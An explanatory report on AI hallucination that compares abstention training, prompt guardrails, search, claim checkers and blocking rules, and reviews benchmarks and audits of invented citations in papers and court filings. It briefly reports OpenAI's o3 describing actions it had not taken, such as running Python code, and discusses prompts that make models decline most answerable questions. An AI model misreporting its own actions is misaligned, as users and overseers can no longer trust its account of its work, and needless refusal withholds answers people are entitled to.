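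This was a small experiment, with all twelve reinforcement-learning runs taking about 24 hours in total on one machine. Wei and colleagues had much better results with a similar reward and a different set-up. The marking program accepted only answers that matched a reference list, and a human check of 150 responses found 40 correct ones that it had marked wrong. The error rates are therefore too high, but we cannot use this sample to correct them because it was not representative. Terven and colleagues found that the selector still led on TriviaQA after the corrections.

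### Changing only the instructions

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The prompt asks the model to state its confidence and gives it five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. It also tells the model that a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4, so answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only above 70% confidence. The model never receives these points. I-CALM is therefore a guardrail, and its effect disappears when the instructions are removed.

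After each abstention, the researchers made the model guess anyway to see whether abstaining had prevented an error or withheld a correct answer. On PopQA, a test that emphasises little-known facts, GPT-5 mini normally answered 97% of the questions and got 53% of its answers wrong. With I-CALM, it answered 56% and got 36% of them wrong. It had withheld 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones.

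Simply telling models to say "I don't know" when uncertain was far worse at separating wrong answers from right ones. With that instruction, GPT-5 mini answered only 29% of the questions. Its error rate fell to 22%, but it withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters answered 0.2% of the questions, too few to be useful, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70%.

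A few sentences in the prompt can thus greatly change how often a model refuses to answer, without any change to its weights. It's easy to make a model more cautious but much harder to make it cautious about the right questions, and I-CALM's advantage there was uneven. Averaged over the three models, it separated right from wrong answers 28.7% better than the strongest alternative that answered the same number of questions. But for GPT-5 mini, ranking the answers by the model's stated confidence and keeping the top 56% gave a slightly lower error rate than I-CALM, 32% instead of 36%.

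### What happened in commercial models

Progress in commercial models has not been steady. In 2025, OpenAI reported in its system card that its new reasoning models o3 and o4-mini hallucinated more than their predecessors, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more*. The research laboratory Transluce also found that o3 often described actions it had not taken, such as running Python code when it had no way to do so. A plausible but unproven explanation is that o3's training rewarded correct answers without penalizing wrong ones, which increased hallucination in Wei and colleagues' small models.

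Reasoning does not have to make a model guess more. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini reasons before it answers, as o4-mini does, but it made far fewer errors.

OpenAI tested the factual accuracy of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous leading model, and was less likely to repeat the reported error. The improvement was largest when the models had little time to reason, which suggests that it does not come only from longer reasoning. However, the test favours any new model because it includes only conversations in which an older model failed, and a new model with the same overall error rate would fail on partly different questions.

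OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark" and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12.2%, where lower is better. The benchmark appears to measure false claims about the model's own abilities, because the same page describes Astra as three times less likely to misrepresent what it can do. Falsely claiming to have sent an email is a hallucination, but the scores do not show how often Astra gets a date or a name wrong. Later the same month, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* announced two cheaper models and attributed their factual accuracy to training methods similar to Astra's.

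*Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Anthropic makes honesty a core aim of training for Claude Mythos Preview and defines honesty to include not guessing when confidence is low. The model scored best of any Claude model on nearly every honesty measure in its system card. Like OpenAI's results, these compare a company's new model with its own older ones, and they do not separate the effect of abstention training from the effect of the model being larger or better informed.

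### Would better marking change what companies sell?

Kalai and colleagues call hallucination a "socio-technical" problem, because a better scoring method has no effect until the influential leaderboards adopt it. They quote the 2025 AI Index report, which found that researchers had been slow to adopt hallucination benchmarks. They think adding more of these benchmarks will not help while hundreds of others reward guessing.

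But commercial pressure may be a bigger reason than leaderboards that models guess. A customer who reads "I don't know" has an immediate reason to try a competitor, while one who gets a fluent but false answer may never find out that it was wrong. If customers choose this way, a company has a motive to train its models to guess even if benchmarks don't reward it. Preference ratings can have a similar effect. When Wei and colleagues trained their two models on preferences between answers, using reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, the closed-book share of wrong answers rose from 61.4% to 62.5% for Qwen and from 53.1% to 57.8% for Llama.

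Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty for an error would reflect the harm it does, which differs between applications and users. The proposal for explicit thresholds partly addresses this. If a model responded properly to a stated threshold, the company would not have to choose one level of caution for everybody. A quiz game could set the threshold at zero and a pharmacy at 99%. The models that Terven and colleagues trained were far from responding this well, since they answered almost as many questions at a threshold of 85% as at 65%.

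Some customers also pay for caution. In OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, the head of applied research at Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, praises the model because it "surfaces unsupported assumptions". OpenAI chose the testimonial, so it is weak evidence of what most customers want, but it makes sense that a law firm would rather see a gap in a draft than an invented case. OpenAI also sold gpt-5-thinking-mini, although the model declined half of the questions on SimpleQA and scored lower on accuracy than its predecessor.

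That decision may have done the company little harm, because a chatbot that cannot recall a fact can often look it up and still give the customer an answer. But search does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong marking still rewards an invented answer whenever the search finds nothing.

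## What do search, checkers and other guardrails achieve?

Search can supply facts that a model never learned or cannot recall. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered only 22% of questions correctly without search. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger GPT-5-thinking reached 95.1% with web search. The models differ in size, so search does not account for the whole gap. About 3% of the test's items contain errors, so 95.1% is close to the highest score anyone could expect.

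SimpleQA questions suit a search engine because each has one short answer that some web page is likely to contain. Search helps much less when people ask for explanations, comparisons or advice, which require a model to choose, read and combine several sources.

### One question through a pipeline

Suppose a user asks an assistant for the title and main result of Adam Kalai's dissertation. In a carefully built product, the model first writes a search query. A search engine returns some pages, and the program adds their text to the prompt. The product's instructions tell the model to answer only from these pages and to cite one of them for every claim. A second model compares each claim with the page it cites, and a rule blocks any claim that fails. The user then reads what is left. A false statement can still get through at every stage:

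| Stage | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Deciding to search | The model recognises Kalai's name and answers from memory |
| Finding documents | The search returns the page of another researcher called Kalai |
| Reading | The search finds the right CV, but the model copies the title of a paper listed next to the dissertation |
| Citing | The model cites a library record, which confirms the title, for a result that the record does not mention |
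| Checking | The second model finds the invented result plausible for the same reason as the first |
| Blocking | The rule tests whether the model repeats its answer, and the model repeats the same error |
| Human review | The user sees that the library record exists and does not open the dissertation |

A model that chooses when to search must detect that it lacks the answer. Fan and colleagues did not test search, but they asked models 350 short questions about obscure or invented things. The models were more likely to decline questions about invented artworks or research papers than questions about real but little-known ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that obscure items leave enough traces in the training data for models to guess rather than decline. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error about Karpathy's paper had a similar cause, and the same false familiarity could lead a model to skip a search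 it needs. A product can avoid this by searching every time, but that makes its answers slower and more expensive.

The search may also find pages on the right topic that do not contain the answer. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini ten questions with passages of this kind, and the model answered three of them anyway. When two passages contradicted each other, it picked an answer in all ten cases.

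Models have become better at sticking to a document they are given. The company Vectara runs a leaderboard that tests whether models' summaries contain anything that isn't in the source text. So many models scored near the top that the company replaced the test with a harder one.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

HalluHard tests all of this on more demanding questions. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations, and half from papers with more than 1,000. After each of the first two answers, another language model plays the user and writes a follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns. Each question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

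To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions from each subject except programming, where they used all 200. They checked up to five claims from each answer. Their program looks for the cited source, reads the full text where it can, and counts the claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. In one example, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge and cited the paper that introduced the test. The paper exists, but SimpleQA's questions were meant to have answers that do not change over time.

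Programming answers seldom cite anything, so there the checker looks through the whole answer for packages, functions and settings that do not exist. One such error makes the whole answer a hallucination. Fan and colleagues tested two models both with and without web search. These are their hallucination rates, in per cent:

| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking alone | GPT-5.2-thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 alone | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
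|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research questions | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved the average rate for Opus and cut it by a little under a third for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases and Opus's rate on programming went up slightly, but both increases are small enough to be due to chance. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may do better.

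A true claim still counts as a hallucination if the cited source does not support it, so an 84% rate does not mean that 84% of what Opus wrote about research was false. A model without search also has to cite from memory, which is a harsh test. The rates with search are fairer because the model could look for a suitable source before citing it.

On research questions, search cut the share of claims that cited a nonexistent or wrong source from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus. But even with search, the cited source did not support 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims and 29.5% of Opus's. Search was therefore most effective against the errors that are easiest to catch. A reader can find out in a minute that a paper does not exist, but may have to read all of a real paper to find out that it does not contain a particular result.

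Fan and colleagues attribute many of these failures to papers that are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results. Opus cited more encyclopedic pages, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers, so Opus's lower rate may come partly from choosing sources that are easier to read, and not only from reading more carefully.

Forcing a model to cite its sources gives a reader or a checker something to check a claim against, but it does not make the claim true. It also doesn't help with sentences that have no citation, and HalluHard's rates for law, research and medicine exclude those sentences. A citation is useful only if someone can open it. Fan and colleagues left Google's Gemini models out of the search comparison because their checker could not open the links that Gemini's search returned.

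Errors also carried over from one turn to the next. In the subjects with citations, hallucination rates rose as conversations went on, and 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared later. The model receives the whole conversation each time it replies, including its own mistakes, so a filter that removed a bad reference from the first answer might improve later ones too. In programming, the rate fell because users' requests narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

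### Legal research

Lawyers were among the first professionals to use products that search before they answer. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested AI research tools from legal publishers and found that they hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. Those tools are now old, but Fan and colleagues still took 200 of their 250 legal questions from the study.

With search, GPT-5.2 failed on 35.6% of its legal claims and Opus on 33.0%. These rates don't show whether legal AI has improved, because Fan and colleagues tested general-purpose models on the open web, not specialised tools with a database of cases, and counted failures per claim instead of per answer. If an answer contains five claims and each has an independent one-in-three chance of failing, at least one will fail 87% of the time. Real failures probably cluster in the same answers, which would lower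 that figure, but the failure rate per answer would probably still be higher than the rate per claim.

Search may also help less in law because the model has to apply the rule as well as find it. One of the questions concerns a mechanic on trial for assault. A witness wants to testify that, the night before the alleged assault, the mechanic spoke of going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. A search engine can find the rule on second-hand statements and its exceptions, but the model still has to determine whether an exception applies.

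More reasoning seems to have helped GPT-5.2 at least as much as search did. At its highest reasoning effort and without search, it failed on 25.7% of legal claims, ten percentage points fewer than with search at the default effort. But more effort did not always help, since it did better at low effort (28.8%) than at medium (33.5%). Opus's failure rate stayed at about 45% at every effort level.

### Calculators and code

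A calculator is the most dependable of these tools because its arithmetic is correct every time, whereas a search engine can return a page that is wrong. The model writes an expression, the calculator evaluates it, and the program adds the result to the prompt. The model may still divide where it should multiply, copy the result incorrectly or not use the calculator at all. A model's report of using a tool is not evidence that it used one. OpenAI's o3, for example, described running Python code when it had no way to do so.

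Running a program can expose invented functions. For example, a model may write `pandas.read_jsonl("data.jsonl")`, although the Python data library pandas has no function of that name. The program stops at this line with an error message, which the model can use to correct the code. This would catch many of the errors in HalluHard's programming section, where invented functions or settings were more common than invented packages. But a program can run without an error and still calculate the wrong thing, such as the average of a column of prices instead of the total.

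### A second model as checker

A checker splits a draft answer into separate claims, looks for evidence on each and labels the claim as supported or unsupported. The product can then delete the unsupported claims or have the model that wrote the draft correct them.

How well a checker works depends on what it reads. SAFE, a widely used checker, runs five searches for each claim and reads only the short extracts in Google's results. It may reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table or footnote, or accept a false one because an extract is ambiguous. Fan and colleagues built a checker that opens the full pages and PDFs and selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. It searches up to five times, stopping when it has enough evidence.

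They compared both checkers, and an OpenAI model with web search, with the judgements of two postgraduate students on more than 120 claims about research papers:

| Compared | Agreement on whether the source is right | Agreement on whether it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The two students with each other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's checker with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with search and the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
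| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

A checker that misjudges 12% of claims could still be very useful. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 300 are unsupported, and the checker misjudges 12% of each kind. It removes 264 of the unsupported claims and leaves 36, but it also removes 84 of the 700 supported claims. The share of unsupported claims falls from 30% to about 5.5%.

This calculation assumes that the checker is no more likely to fail on claims that the first model got wrong than on other claims. But the two models may have learned the same misconception from the same web pages, in which case the checker will approve the error. A checker that reads documents is less likely to make this mistake than one that relies on its own memory, but both models may still find the same unreliable page. Using a checker from a different company should help somewhat, though companies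 train their models on much of the same text.

The same doubt applies to HalluHard's results. Its checker runs on GPT-5-mini, which is one of the models under test and is closely related to several others. The comparison with the students is reassuring, but it covers only ten answers, all about research.

### Repeated answers and blocking rules

Some guardrails need no documents. A program can ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning, but this misses any error the model repeats.

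Hintsanen combines this test with two others in a rule that blocks weakly supported answers. The program calculates three numbers between 0 and 1:

- *A* is the share of three answers that agree with the majority.
- *P* is the overlap in wording between the original answer and the answer to a rephrased question.
- *C* is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the documents supplied, or 0 if there are none.

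The support deficit is *S* = 1 − (*A* + *P* + *C*)/3, and the program blocks the answer if *S* is above 0.55. If a model gives three different birthdays and has no documents, *A* is one-third and *C* is 0. Even if *P* is 1, *S* is about 0.56, so the program blocks the answer.

Hintsanen compared this rule with a simple instruction to abstain when the evidence is insufficient, and with a composite of the two that withholds an answer if either the model declines or the rule blocks it. The test had 50 questions in five groups of ten. In the first group, the documents contained the answer. In the others, the answer was missing, the documents contradicted each other, the documents were on the right topic but did not help, or the prompt demanded a confident answer to a question that the model could not answer. The models were already old when the paper appeared in 2026, since OpenAI had released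 them in 2023 and 2024. Their hallucination rates were:

| Model | No guardrail | Instruction | Blocking rule | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |

Hintsanen concludes that neither guardrail is sufficient alone. The figures for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini do not support this, because the instruction alone removed every hallucination. For GPT-3.5-turbo, adding the rule prevented one more hallucination in 50 questions. With the instruction, whether alone or in the composite, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each declined one of the ten questions they could have answered. The rule alone blocked none of the ten.

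The rule failed mainly on contradictory documents, where GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still gave seven unjustified answers out of ten. The model chose one of the two documents and stuck to it, so its answers agreed with one another and used words from the text. With the lowest values Hintsanen reports for these cases (*A* of 0.67, *P* of 0.46 and *C* of 0.26), *S* is about 0.54, just low enough for the answer to pass. Hintsanen suggests adding a separate check for contradictions between documents.

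A further test can't show whether the rule separates correct answers from hallucinations, because it counted every answer as a hallucination, even a correct one. Hintsanen gave the models 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions, without any documents. With the instruction, GPT-3.5-turbo declined only 62 of them, while the blocking rule stopped between 98 and 100 answers from every model. A program that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and the rule comes close to doing that when there are no documents. *C* is then always 0, so an answer passes only if *A* and *P* add up to at least 1.35, and ordinary variation in wording can easily keep them below that.

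The composite also requires many calls to the model. Hintsanen puts the number at 22 per question, although the steps the paper lists add up to only seven. Either number would be hard to justify for casual conversation, as Hintsanen accepts, but might be reasonable for medical or legal questions.

The instruction worked much better here than in the experiments of Zong and colleagues, where a similar one made GPT-5 mini far too cautious. The likely reason is that most of Hintsanen's questions came with documents. Checking whether a short passage contains an answer is much easier for a model than judging whether it remembers a fact correctly. If so, an instruction to abstain is most useful when combined with retrieval.

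### People as the last check

Human reviewers can catch errors that every automatic check has missed, but thorough review is slow. The two students who helped test HalluHard's checker needed around ten hours for ten answers, because they had to understand the papers before they could judge the claims. In 7.5% of cases, they still disagreed about whether the source supported the claim.

Few users would spend an hour checking one answer. Most will see that the cited paper exists and has a relevant title, and move on. That was a reasonable way to catch invented references, but search has made those much rarer. Citations may make the remaining errors more persuasive, since a false claim looks better supported when it links to a real paper. A product could reduce the work of checking by showing the exact passage next to each claim, so that readers don't have to search the whole paper.

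### The case for guardrails

Careful people look things up, and nobody concludes from this that their memories are defective. A lawyer checks a case before citing it, even if she thinks she remembers it, and a librarian who does not know a dissertation title consults the catalogue. People who want a fix in the model sometimes treat search as a crutch, but it seems odd to demand that a language model answer everything from its weights when we would call a person careless for answering everything from memory.

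Search is the only way for a model to get facts newer than its training data. Fan and colleagues also recommend it for questions about obscure facts. They consider errors on these questions an intrinsically difficult problem, because new obscure facts appear all the time. They are more hopeful about claims that the cited source does not support, and think that more computing power and better reading of the documents can reduce them.

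Guardrails can also let a model answer questions it would otherwise decline. If a model with search doesn't know the answer, it can look for it and say "I don't know" only if it finds nothing.

The strongest objection is that guardrails still depend on the model they surround. The model writes the search query, reads the pages and decides whether they answer the question. On HalluHard's research questions, GPT-5.2 with web search had a hallucination rate of 52.6%, compared with 29.6% for Opus with web search. The companies' search tools also differ, so the models may not account for the whole gap. But a model that can say when a page does not contain the answer will make fewer errors with any search tool, and that ability has to come from training.

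## How often do current models hallucinate?

In autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 4.2% on OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark and 50% on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. Lower is better on both. The second figure comes from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, which runs AA-Omniscience. The two results are compatible because OpenAI's benchmark appears to cover false claims about the model's own abilities. But someone who saw only the first result would trust the model much more than someone who saw only the second.

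### What the rate on AA-Omniscience means

AA-Omniscience consists of hard questions about business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, the company explains that an AI agent wrote the original 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources. A response can be correct, partly correct, incorrect or an abstention. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, for the current version, defines the rate as:

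hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + abstained)

The formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. To find how often the model states something false, we multiply the rate by the share of questions it did not get right.

Suppose a model answers 50% of the questions correctly and has a rate of 86%. It then gives false answers to 0.86 × 50%, or 43%, of all questions. A model that answers 45% correctly and has a rate of 4.2% gives false answers to 0.042 × 55%, or about 2.3%. The first model answers slightly more questions correctly but gives almost 19 times as many false answers.

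The rate is a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, but it is easy to mistake for a share of all questions. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) says that Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22% of the questions in one comparison. But according to figures that Artificial Analysis published in spring 2026, 22% was Grok's rate by the formula above. If Grok answered half of the questions correctly, it gave false answers to only 11% of all the questions.

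The rate can also rise when a model improves. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, answers 25 wrongly and abstains on 25, its rate is 25 wrong answers out of the 50 questions it didn't get right, or 50%. Suppose a newer version correctly answers 20 of the questions the old one abstained on and makes the same 25 errors. Its rate is 25/30, or 83%, although it gives 20 more correct answers and no more wrong ones.

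A model can have a low hallucination rate even if it answers few questions correctly. In June 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's published list was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that size cannot answer many of the questions correctly, so it must have declined or only partly answered nearly all the rest.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

When Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), no model got more than 39% of the questions right. Only three leading models gave more correct answers than wrong ones. Here are those results beside later ones:

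| Model | Version of the test | Right | Hallucination rate | False answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 1 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 | 54% | 91% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 63% | 51% | 19% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 | 50% | 15% | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.1 | 48% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high reasoning) | 1.1 | 58% | 11% | 5% |
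| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 57% | 12% |

The last column follows from the two before it. Artificial Analysis gives Fable 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Fable was therefore wrong on 12% of the questions. It did not answer 21% correctly, so its rate is 12/21, or 57%. The 91% for Gemini 3 Flash comes from TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*, and the model's accuracy comes from Artificial Analysis.

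Hallucination rates varied widely among leading models at the end of September 2026, from 15% for Gemini 4 Argon to 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 54% for GPT-6.1 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Argon was five percentage points less accurate than Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro, so part of its low rate may have come from giving up correct answers. Even so, the share of questions that leading models answer falsely has fallen substantially since 2025.

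When Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1 in October, it removed questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on the new version, so easier questions do not explain the improvement. But the company also corrected ambiguous and erroneous questions, which may have lowered the rates of cautious models a lot. Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4% between the two versions, while Astra's hardly changed. Argon makes few errors, so faulty questions could have caused a large share of those it made on the original version.

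A model's hallucination rate also depends on its reasoning setting. Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% with high reasoning when Artificial Analysis first reported on it in October. In November, its rate with medium reasoning was 4%, the lowest of any model on the test. Voss gives the figure as 4.2% and describes it as the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. More reasoning may lead a model to answer questions it would otherwise have declined to answer.

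Which model is best depends on how much an error costs. These scores per hundred questions use the penalties that correspond to confidence thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%:

| Model | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high reasoning) | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Fable leads clearly when a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct answer gains. With a penalty of 3, the three models are too close to rank, and with a penalty of 9 their order reverses, though Fable might abstain more if told about the penalty. A user who already has an answer needs to know the share of given answers that are false. Leaving partly correct answers aside, this is about 13% for Fable and 4% for Argon.

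Jackson and colleagues suggest that models that have less knowledge but rarely guess may suit products with search, because they leave the questions they cannot answer to search. High scores do not seem to come from memorising published questions, since scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

### Easy questions that must be right every time

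AA-Omniscience covers hard questions, so it doesn't measure how often a model fails at easy tasks. To measure that, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues built a test at Google DeepMind from tasks that most people can do without special knowledge (*Humanity's First Exam*, 2026). In one task, the model is shown some coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it is shown a neon sign and has to give the colour of the third letter of each word.

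The test has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variations, which change details such as the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The researchers kept an original question only if it was simple, ordinary people could relate to it, and a leading model's failure on it would look absurd. At least one of five models from the first half of 2026 also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts.

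Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt, and they got at least one of four attempts right in every family of prompts. When every attempt had to be right, their average fell to 85.8%. On that measure, GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, and the lowest plotted score for any model was 18.6%.

Simple multiplication explains most of the fall. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will be right four times in a row about 89% of the time (0.97⁴) and 20 times in a row about 54% of the time. A person who asks one question may hardly notice a 3% error rate, but an automated process that needs 20 such steps to go right would fail almost half the time.

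A wrong count of the mugs is an intrinsic hallucination, so search would not help. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped with these much less than with text questions. But the best models could solve every kind of task at least some of the time. A program that asked the same question several times and took the most common answer might therefore correct many of their errors, although the test does not measure this.

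The researchers chose tasks on which at least one model had failed, so the scores do not measure how reliable models are on everyday questions. Scores on ordinary easy questions would probably be higher. The test does show that a model can fail at random on tasks it is able to do, which is easy to miss when each question is asked only once.

### Invented references in scientific papers

How many hallucinations reach readers depends on the models, how often people use them, and how carefully people check the output. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this for one kind of error by checking 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from a 10% sample of recent articles in PubMed Central, a collection of journal articles.

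The researchers first looked up each title in an index of academic works, which matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that were unlikely to be academic works, such as news articles, leaving 2.33% unmatched. After the researchers corrected badly extracted titles, 1.54% remained. They searched for these on Google Scholar and accepted a reference if they found the work there or found consistent evidence that several papers had cited it.

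Some real references fail all these checks because of formatting errors or because no database lists them. The share of references that failed was fairly steady before chatbots came into wide use, but it rose sharply in 2023. Zhao and colleagues count only the excess over the earlier level as hallucinated. They estimate 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that trends up to August continued through December. This figure is a statistical estimate, not a count of references confirmed to be invented.

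An audit estimated that invented references made up 0.21% of all references on bioRxiv in August 2025, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. These shares are far below the 20% to 91% that experimenters found between 2023 and 2025 when they asked models to suggest references. The two sets of figures are compatible because the audit covers all references, most of which presumably did not come from a model, and because authors catch some of the invented ones before they post a paper.

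Language models are by far the most likely cause of the rise, though other causes are possible in principle. The timing fits, and papers with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing had more unmatched references, as did the arXiv subfields that used AI most (a correlation of 0.44).

The steepest increase began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the arrival of AI search and research assistants that compile citations automatically. Search greatly reduced citations of nonexistent or wrong sources in HalluHard, but a tool that fabricates a smaller share of its references can still add more fabricated ones to the literature if many more authors use it to write their bibliographies.

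The estimate is probably too low because the audit checked only for titles that do not exist. It would miss a real paper cited for a finding it does not contain. Zhao and colleagues think this error is more common than invented titles and much harder to detect.

Most of the affected papers contain only a few invented references among many real ones. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with half or more unmatched rose by 0.1 points. A reviewer who checks three references in such a paper will probably find that all three exist.

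Looking up a title is one of the easiest guardrails to build, but existing checks miss most nonexistent references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of them pass arXiv's moderation, which does not systematically check reference lists. They also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their journal versions and found that 85.3% of those references remained. Some invented works now have entries in Google Scholar because papers cite them, so a lookup may appear to confirm that they exist. Developers also train models on these papers, so future models may learn the invented titles.

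### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a worldwide database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions that involve hallucinated material, usually invented citations. He normally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, not if the other side merely alleged it. However, he includes some decisions in which the use of AI remained unconfirmed.

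The database had 149 cases in June 2025 (eDiscovery Today, 2025) and 1,545 a year later, according to the blog post *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the AI vendor Vaquill (2026), which cites Charlotin's page. Voss gives 1,598 American cases for June 2026, but this may be the worldwide total, since the American figure in October was lower. A separate British tracker reached 100 cases in October 2026, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

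These counts do not give a rate, because nobody knows how many court filings were written with AI. They also exclude invented citations that no judge noticed. Part of the growth probably comes from judges and opponents learning to check citations, and from people reporting cases to the database. Still, a fourteenfold increase in 16 months is hard to explain by better detection alone.

### More errors from better models

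The number of false statements that reach readers equals the number of answers people ask for, times the share that are false, times the share of false ones that nobody catches. The total can rise even as the share of false answers falls.

The number of invented references published each year can rise even as models invent them less often. Suppose that authors take a million references from chatbots in one year, that 20% are invented, and that the authors catch 90% of the invented ones. They then publish 20,000 invented references. A few years later, better models invent only 5%, but authors take six million references in a year and catch only 80% of the invented ones, so they publish 60,000.

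Zhao and colleagues have some evidence that authors who cited nonexistent works have been writing more. Compared with similar authors, they increased their output 1.9-fold on arXiv and 3.1-fold on SSRN from the years before 2023 to 2025. There is less evidence about checking, though it would be natural for people to check less as they come across fewer errors.

Neither the audit nor the court cases can show how often the newest models invent citations. The audit's data end in 2025, before Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released the models with the lowest shares of false answers on AA-Omniscience. Courts issue their decisions some time after the filings they criticise, and many people use older or cheaper models than the top-ranked ones.

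## How do laboratories tell a fix in the model from a guardrail around it?

A model's error rate can fall for several reasons, and the rate alone does not show which. Suppose a tester puts 100 factual questions to an old model, which answers 50 correctly and 40 wrongly and abstains on 10. The developer builds three successors, called Cautious, Informed and Searching, and each gives only 10 wrong answers. Cautious has learned to abstain more often. Informed has learned more facts. Searching has the same weights as the old model, but the product around it adds a search engine.

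| Model | As sold: right | As sold: wrong | As sold: abstained | Closed-book: right | Closed-book: wrong | Closed-book: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Cautious | 45 | 10 | 45 | 45 | 10 | 45 |
| Informed | 80 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Searching | 80 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 40 | 10 |

The developer could truthfully advertise any of the three as making 75% fewer errors. A tester can distinguish Cautious from the other two by counting right answers and abstentions separately, but has to remove the search engine to tell Informed from Searching. Without it, Searching gives 40 wrong answers again, so its improvement came from a guardrail. Cautious and Informed keep their low error rates without guardrails, so both contain a fix in the model.

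A single published hallucination rate could hide all this. The AA-Omniscience formula, which leaves out correct answers, would put Cautious at 18% and Informed at 50%, although both give the same number of false answers.

Comparing the models question by question reveals more than the totals do. Of the 40 questions the old model got wrong, Informed now gets 30 right, while Cautious declines 30. Cautious also declines five that the old model got right. If the old model had declined a random three-quarters of the questions it answered, it would also have given only 10 wrong answers, but only 12 or 13 correct ones. Cautious gave 45, so it must have some information about which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

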